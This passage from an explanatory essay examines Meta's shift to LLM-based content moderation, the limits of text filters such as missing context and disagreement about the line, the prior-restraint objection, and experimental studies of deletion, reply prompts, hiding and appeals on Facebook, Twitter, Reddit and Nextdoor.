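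Meta's models learned partly from human reviewers' past decisions on appeals, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. Those decisions give Meta a large supply of difficult examples, but the models can also learn the reviewers' habits and mistakes. As people make fewer decisions, Meta will have fewer new human examples to train on, unless it pays experts to keep producing them.

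Meta also told staff to switch the underlying model from Google's Gemini to its own Muse Spark. Two models can apply the same rule differently, so results from one may not hold for the other.

### "13 percent fewer mistakes"

Meta's main evidence is still the two averages mentioned earlier: 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and 10% more violations found. It gave both figures in June and repeated them to the *Guardian* in November as results from its "latest tests". Meta hasn't said how far the switch to Muse Spark had gone by then, or which model the tests used.

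A comparison with human reviewers is the right kind of evidence, because people also make many mistakes. But the published averages aren't broken down by language or rule. The invented figures below show why that matters, assuming that people and an LLM have judged the same posts.

| Language of post | Mistakes by people | Mistakes by the LLM | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 900 | 720 | −20% |
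| All others | 100 | 150 | +50% |
| Total | 1,000 | 870 | −13% |

In this example, Meta could truthfully report 13% fewer mistakes overall, even though mistakes in other languages rose by 50%. The same could happen if the LLM did better on nudity and worse on bullying.

Meta also hasn't published the starting figures, so finding 10% more violations could mean catching 88 in every 100 instead of 80, or 22 instead of 20. The total number of mistakes also depends on how many decisions the LLMs make. If they make 13% fewer mistakes per decision but twice as many decisions, the total rises by 74%.

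To decide what counts as a mistake, Meta compares its systems' decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. This is a sensible standard if those reviewers agree with one another, but experts often disagree about bullying and hate speech, and Meta gives no figure for how often its reviewers agree.

### What employees reported

Employees gave the *Guardian* a much less favourable account in November. They described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff (quoted in Heer, 2026, *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*). Harrison Dupré reports that one employee tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found they no longer existed. Another said that even people who knew someone at Meta struggled to reach anyone who could fix a complicated case. Sources had already complained to the *Financial Times* in June that the models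 were hiding or removing harmless posts and that Meta had too few ways to measure the models' performance. Meta disputed this.

These employees are anonymous, and they have reasons to dislike the change because their colleagues are losing their jobs. They also see the cases that go wrong more often than the ones that go right. But they complain that the models do worst with nuance and with languages other than English, and Meta's averages don't show how the models do on either.

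Employees also described fast, sweeping removals at politically sensitive moments. An LLM could plausibly cause these even if it made fewer mistakes overall. If a thousand reviewers see an unfamiliar political slogan, only some will misread it. If a single model with one set of instructions misreads it, it will probably do so every time, and it can remove the slogan everywhere within minutes. If someone notices, the mistake may also be easier to correct, because engineers can change the instructions once and restore all the posts.

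Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times as many per month, according to bdnews24.com's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). The group can count only the cases it hears about, so some of the increase may be due to it becoming better known. The figures also don't separate wrongful takedowns from justified ones, or decisions by AI from decisions by people. Meta denied enforcing its rules according to anyone's politics.

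Keeping the old system would have had drawbacks too. Heer quotes the journalist Charles Arthur, who points out that human moderators suffer from constant exposure to the worst material, while replacing them means losing jobs and accountability. Heer blames the size of Meta's platforms for the lack of a good option.

### The Oversight Board's inquiry

Meta's Oversight Board welcomed the March announcement with reservations. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, hoped for fewer wrongful removals, better moderation in neglected languages and less exposure of reviewers to disturbing material. They also warned that AI systems still have trouble with sarcasm, humour and coded language, can be biased or invent facts, and may not keep up with a fast-moving crisis.

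They also mentioned better explanations for users as a benefit. An LLM can write a longer explanation than "this post broke our rules", but Liu and colleagues' results suggest that a fluent explanation may still misstate the policy. Meta would therefore have to check the reasons as well as the decisions before users could rely on the explanations in an appeal.

On 1 October 2026 the Oversight Board opened an inquiry into how companies should use LLMs for moderation. It asked for public comments on how the models compare with classifiers and human reviewers, when they should pass a case to a person, and how outsiders should test them. The inquiry will also draw on the Board's early access to Meta's new system, according to the Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026).

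That access is confidential, so the Board may learn things that it can't publish. In March, its co-chairs had asked Meta to publish its test results, including those from deliberate attempts to make the systems fail, and to show how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones. Eight months later, when the *Guardian* asked about its new systems, Meta provided two worldwide averages.

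## Are there limits that better models cannot remove?

Even detailed results from Meta would measure only its current filters, not how good a filter could become. Some critics think filters can improve only so far. *The Scale Is Just Unfathomable* (Gillespie, 2018) lists three limitations that "may be impossible to overcome": filters lack context, users evade them, and ideas of what is offensive keep changing.

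No text filter can catch nearly all abuse while removing almost no acceptable posts. This is because whether a post is abusive depends partly on facts outside its text, people disagree about what counts as abuse, and authors adapt to whatever filter they face. At the volume of a large platform, even a small error rate also means millions of wrong decisions.

### Facts outside the text

Suppose 100 of 20,000 comments on a forum are abusive, and 20 of them are worded exactly like 60 acceptable ones, such as "You're dead on Saturday!" A filter that receives only the text can't tell which of these 80 comments are abusive, however good the model is. If it leaves them all up, it catches at most 80% of the abuse. If it removes them all, 60 of its 160 removals are wrong even if it makes no other mistakes, so its precision is at most 62.5%.

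Engineers can, however, give the model more information. Suppose that with the thread and the accounts' history, a model could correctly classify all but ten of the 80 comments, five abusive and five acceptable. It could then catch 95% of the abuse without wrongly removing any comments. Most people would accept that as "nearly all".

So the claim about context holds, because some of the relevant facts are never recorded. The number of errors that must remain depends on how much abuse is ambiguous and how much private information the platform is willing to process. The ambiguous share could be large. In the small Wikipedia experiment described earlier, more than half of the comments that raters called toxic in context had looked acceptable without it.

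### Disagreement about the line

A platform can settle disagreement about what counts as abuse by writing a policy. If the policy allows "Smile, love, you'd be prettier", a filter that lets the comment through has made no mistake, and a reader who finds it abusive disagrees with the policy.

This reply works, but it changes what the filter is supposed to achieve. A filter could apply a policy perfectly and still leave up a lot of what users consider abuse. Gillespie thinks many cases have a right answer only for particular people, communities or nations that have debated their standards. If so, a platform with a billion users can't have one filter that satisfies them all, however good the model.

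People who apply the same policy also still disagree about some posts. If two equally qualified reviewers disagree about ten posts in every 100, any filter must contradict one of them on each of those ten, so its average agreement with the two can't exceed 95%. A platform can raise that limit by making the policy more precise, but the policy may then fit unusual cases badly.

### Adaptation

Evading a filter takes effort, and spammers give up when it costs more than they earn. People who write abuse are constrained instead by the need for their target to understand the message. If the target can decode a disguised message from general knowledge, a good model can probably learn to decode it too.

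Private references are the exception. Suppose a man writes "Lovely blue door" to a former partner who has moved without telling him her new address. She understands the threat at once, but a model would need to know that she has moved and that her new door is blue. The model is again missing facts, but here the sender is exploiting that on purpose.

Filters lose accuracy as spammers and abusers adapt, unless engineers keep updating them. Adaptation alone does not permanently limit accuracy, because a platform that learns new code words quickly can keep most of its filters' accuracy.

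### Volume and human error

Gillespie quotes Del Harvey, then Twitter's vice president of trust and safety, who in 2014 imagined that 99.999% of tweets posed no risk to anyone. The rest would come to about 150,000 tweets a month. A filter that wrongly flagged one in 100,000 safe tweets would flag about 150,000 safe tweets a month. Even if it caught every dangerous tweet, about half its flags would be wrong.

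Precision is low because dangerous tweets are rare, not because the platform is large. A platform a thousandth the size would have 150 dangerous tweets and 150 false alarms, so its precision would be the same. Errors on a larger platform hurt more people, which is a good reason to care about a limit but doesn't show that one exists.

Human reviewers make mistakes too, as defenders of filters point out, and many of those mistakes have the same causes. Gillespie describes moderators who may have only seconds for each complaint and who usually see posts without their context. A person who sees only the text can't distinguish two identical comments any better than a model can. Human error doesn't remove the limit, but it does weaken the case for returning to human review.

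Any judge with incomplete information, human or machine, will inevitably make some errors, but some filters may still make few. A filter for crude insults might catch nearly all of them while removing almost nothing acceptable, but a filter for veiled threats between people with a private history probably can't be that accurate.

The argument is also risky as a forecast. Older filters flagged most quotations of hate speech. People could easily have mistaken this weakness for a permanent one, but newer LLMs largely avoid it, at least in simple sentences.

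### Checking before publication

Another objection, meant to apply even to a filter that makes no mistakes, is that filtering is a form of prior restraint. A prior restraint stops someone from publishing, whereas ordinary law holds people responsible for what they have published. Laws that required a licence to print a book were early examples of prior restraint. Emma Llansó summed up the objection in the title of a 2020 article, *No Amount of "AI" in Content Moderation Will Solve Filtering's Prior-Restraint Problem*.

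Vargas Penagos (2025), in *The digital prior restraint*, explains why lawyers distrust prior restraints. They delay speech, make the speaker ask for permission or challenge a ban, and require someone to judge a publication by guessing at its effects. An upload filter, which checks posts before they appear, can have all these drawbacks. If it blocks the joke "I'll kill you if you tell me how it ends!", the author has to appeal, and the friend they were writing to may have finished the series before the platform restores the post.

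But the delay and the burden of appealing come mostly from mistakes. A perfect, instant filter would publish every acceptable post at once, and its author would have nothing to appeal. Vargas Penagos himself attributes the delays to wrongly flagged posts and to posts waiting for human review. Two concerns would remain even with a perfect filter. The platform would still have to monitor everyone's posts to find the few violations, and it would block those before anyone else could read them and argue that the rule was wrong.

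Courts and treaties differ on how serious a problem prior restraint is. The American Convention on Human Rights bans prior censorship and allows only later liability. The European Court of Human Rights decided in 1991 that prior restraints are permissible but need "the most careful scrutiny". In 2023 it called some moderation after posting or automatic filtering desirable, so that clearly unlawful comments are removed quickly.

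The prior restraint objection also depends on when the filter acts. According to Gillespie, nearly all platforms in 2018 removed posts only after publishing them. A filter that deletes a comment ten seconds after publication is not strictly a prior restraint, though the commenter may hardly notice the difference.

Platforms defend early checks by pointing to speed. In March 2019 a gunman livestreamed his attack on a mosque in Christchurch, New Zealand. *Algorithmic content moderation* (Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach, 2020) reports that people tried to upload versions of the video to Facebook at least 1.5 million times within 24 hours, and that Facebook blocked about 1.2 million of those attempts before publication. Reviewers could not have worked that fast. But this case was unusually favourable because the software only had to match copies of a video that people had already judged, which it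 cannot do with a newly written threat.

Delay in removing abuse can also suppress speech. Citron and Penney (2024), in *Empowering Speech by Moderating It*, write that victims of cyberstalking and similar abuse typically withdraw from activities online and offline. A threat that stays up for an hour may silence its target for much longer. Early filtering is therefore easiest to justify for severe, recognisable threats and hardest for remarks that might be jokes.

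### Accountability

Gorwa and colleagues argue that a perfectly accurate filter would leave other problems unsolved and might make them worse. Outsiders would find it hard to learn why it had flagged a post. It would also enforce unjust rules efficiently. For example, Facebook's hate-speech rules once protected racial groups but not subgroups such as black children, so a filter that applied those rules perfectly would have consistently failed to protect those subgroups.

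They also worry that people would stop seeing the rules as political choices. They compare this with email, where few users still ask how a provider decides what counts as spam. In *Content moderation, AI, and the question of scale* (2020), Gillespie similarly writes that it is not clear that platforms should automate moderation, even if they could do so effectively.

In 2018, Facebook defended automatically removing suspected terrorist posts by saying it did so only when its tool was confident enough to be more accurate than its reviewers. Gorwa and colleagues found this strange, since one would expect reviewers' judgments to be the standard of accuracy. The claim makes more sense if the tool and a single hurried reviewer are both measured against the pooled judgment of several experts. But the defence doesn't answer the objection, because a company that writes the rules, runs the filter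 and decides the appeals doesn't become more accountable by making fewer mistakes. Outside audits and published reasons for decisions could help, and platforms can provide both without a better model.

Public argument about moderation has continued so far, despite fears that automation would end it. In late 2026, Meta's own employees were complaining about its AI moderation, and the Oversight Board was holding an inquiry into the use of LLMs. The argument may have continued partly because the filters still make visible mistakes.

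### What deletion does to later behaviour

An imperfect filter can still do good in ways beyond removing posts. In *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022) studied what happened after Facebook acted on a comment, using 412 million public English comments posted by 1.3 million adult US users from June to August 2022. Cheng worked at Meta.

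The study concerned Facebook's classifier for violence and incitement. If a comment scored above one threshold, Facebook hid it from readers unless they chose to see all comments. If it scored above a higher threshold, Facebook deleted it and warned the author.

The researchers did not run an experiment, since that would have meant deliberately leaving some harmful comments up. They instead compared comments on either side of each threshold, a method called regression discontinuity. If the threshold were 0.9, comments scoring 0.899 and 0.901 would be nearly alike, but Facebook would be much more likely to delete the second. User reports and other systems also affected some decisions, so the researchers calculated

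effect of deletion = jump in the outcome / jump in the probability of deletion.

Suppose the probability of deletion jumps from 20% to 70% at the threshold, while authors' average number of later violations drops from 0.24 to 0.18. Each deletion then prevents an average of 0.06 / 0.5 = 0.12 later violations.

The table shows the estimates. Violations here are later comments that Facebook hid or deleted. The figures for authors cover the next seven days for people without a recent violation, and the figures for threads cover those that had no more than 20 comments before the deletion.

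| Outcome | Average just below the deletion threshold | Effect of deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Author's later violations | 0.23 | −0.12 |
| Author's later comments | 13 | −4.6 |
| Later violations in the thread | 1.5 | −0.95 |
| Later comments in the thread | 27.7 | −13.2 |

After a comment was deleted, its author's violations fell by about half and their comments by about a third. Over 28 days, the drop in commenting was no longer detectable, but authors still had 0.19 fewer violations. Other people also broke the rules less in shorter threads, so deleting a comment seems to have stopped some quarrels from growing. Deletion had no detectable effect on others in longer threads. Hiding a comment instead of deleting it had no detectable effect either.

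These effects are large, but they apply only to comments near the threshold. Facebook's own systems also counted the violations, so an author who evaded them by writing "k1ll" would appear to have reformed. Comments just above the threshold are also among the most likely to have been deleted wrongly, so some of the change may come from people who had done nothing wrong and became more cautious.

### Asking authors to reconsider

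*Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) describes a gentler approach that Twitter tested in early 2021. All three researchers worked for the company at the time. When someone was about to post an English reply that a classifier scored as offensive, Twitter asked whether they wanted to review it first. They could edit it, delete it or send it unchanged. Of the 219,052 users in the six-week experiment, a randomly chosen half received these prompts.

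Users who got the prompts sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies than the others, and their total number of replies did not fall. They sent 69% of the prompted replies unchanged, edited 22% and cancelled 9%. In a sample of 100 edited replies, 37 had become less offensive and three more offensive. In another 18, the author had only disguised a swear word, for instance with asterisks. Twitter's classifier also counted the offensive replies, so these disguises could explain a little of the improvement.

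The prompts seem to have affected later behaviour too. In the prompted group, 12.9% fewer people wrote at least five offensive replies during the experiment. But people got used to the prompts, cancelling 11% of replies at the first prompt and fewer at each later one.

Reddit has tried something similar with community rules. Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues (2024), in *Post Guidance for Online Communities*, tested a tool that gives people guidance as they draft a post. In a randomised experiment with 97,616 posters in 33 communities, the tool was about as effective for newcomers as for experienced members. Prompts and guidance act before publication, but most of the prior-restraint objection no longer applies if the author can still post the text unchanged.

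### Hiding posts on Nextdoor

The newest large experiments come from Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. In *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, Grüning and Katsaros (2026) report two randomised trials with 100,000 members each. In 2022 Nextdoor hid offensive comments only after someone had reported them. This cut views of such comments by just 12%, probably because many people had read them before they were reported.

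In the second trial, which began in November 2023, Nextdoor scored posts and comments with Perspective as soon as people wrote them. It hid anything that scored 0.70 or more from the feeds of half the members in the trial. Those members viewed offensive posts 95% less. They visited, read and wrote roughly as much as the other half, and they created no fewer offensive posts or comments.

Grüning and Katsaros suspect that hiding doesn't change behaviour because authors don't know it has happened. That fits the Facebook study, where deletion came with a warning and hiding didn't. But the Nextdoor trials didn't directly test this explanation. They varied what members saw, so an offensive author in the test group had much the same audience as one in the control group. Offensive posts also made up only about six of every 10,000 posts that the control group saw, so removing them hardly changed anyone's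 feed.

Filtering had no detectable effect on activity, which is still encouraging for platforms that fear losing users. It also greatly reduced the abuse that readers saw, which is the main purpose of a filter even if nobody behaves better.

Whether users behave better after a post is removed may depend on who removed it, as well as on whether they find out. Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, found that Reddit users complied more with the rules, and censored themselves less, after removals by bots than after removals by human moderators. The study was not an experiment, and the difference may arise because bots handle clearer violations. No moderation action works on everyone. *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (2026) cites studies in which some people became more toxic after bans.

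### How milder actions and appeals reduce the cost of errors

When Twitter checked its classifier before the experiment, raters judged that 5% of the replies it selected were not toxic. Each of these mistakes meant one extra tap for the person replying. If Twitter had deleted the selected replies instead, the same mistakes would have stopped people from posting replies that weren't toxic.

The earlier formula for choosing a threshold also works for milder actions. Its two inputs become *h*, the harm an action does to an acceptable comment, and *b*, the good it does when the comment is abusive. The platform should act when the probability of abuse, *p*, is at least *h* / (*h* + *b*). The table sets the harm of leaving an insult up at 1 and uses invented values for the harms of acting. The estimated benefit of a prompt comes from Twitter's experiment, in which authors cancelled 9% of the replies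 and made roughly another 8% less offensive.

| Action | *h* | *b* | Lowest *p* at which to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion without appeal | 4 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Deletion with appeals that undo half the harm | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Asking the author to reconsider | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.11 |

A platform can therefore use prompts for many doubtful comments that it shouldn't delete. But prompts do little against someone determined to cause harm, who can press "send" anyway, so platforms still need to delete serious threats.

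Appeals also help because an author can supply facts the filter lacked. Someone who wrote "You're dead on Saturday!" can explain that it was about a tennis match. The amount of harm appeals undo depends on what share of authors whose posts were wrongly deleted appeal and win, and on how much of a post's value is left when it returns. If two-thirds of those authors appeal and win, and each recovers three-quarters of their post's value, appeals undo half the harm. If only one in ten does, appeals undo 7.5%, and the threshold for deletion should stay near 0.8.

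Most people don't appeal moderation decisions. Vargas Penagos cites Meta's figures for adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook in the last quarter of 2024, which presumably concern mostly images. Meta acted on 66.6 million pieces of content, and users appealed 3.1 million of those decisions, fewer than 5%. Meta restored 1.3 million pieces after an appeal but only 92,700 without one. Authors who didn't appeal therefore had little chance of getting back a wrongly removed post. A platform could help them by rechecking similar removals whenever an appeal succeeds.

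Users also need to know that the platform has acted on their posts. Grüning and Katsaros note that the DSA requires large platforms to notify users whose posts they remove or demote. They expect that hiding offensive posts and telling the users who wrote them would reduce offensive posting, but their trials did not test this.

Speed also matters, especially for news and live conversation. The European Court of Human Rights has recognised that even a short delay can deprive a publication of all its value. If a platform takes two weeks to restore a comment about a live match on appeal, the conversation will already have ended.
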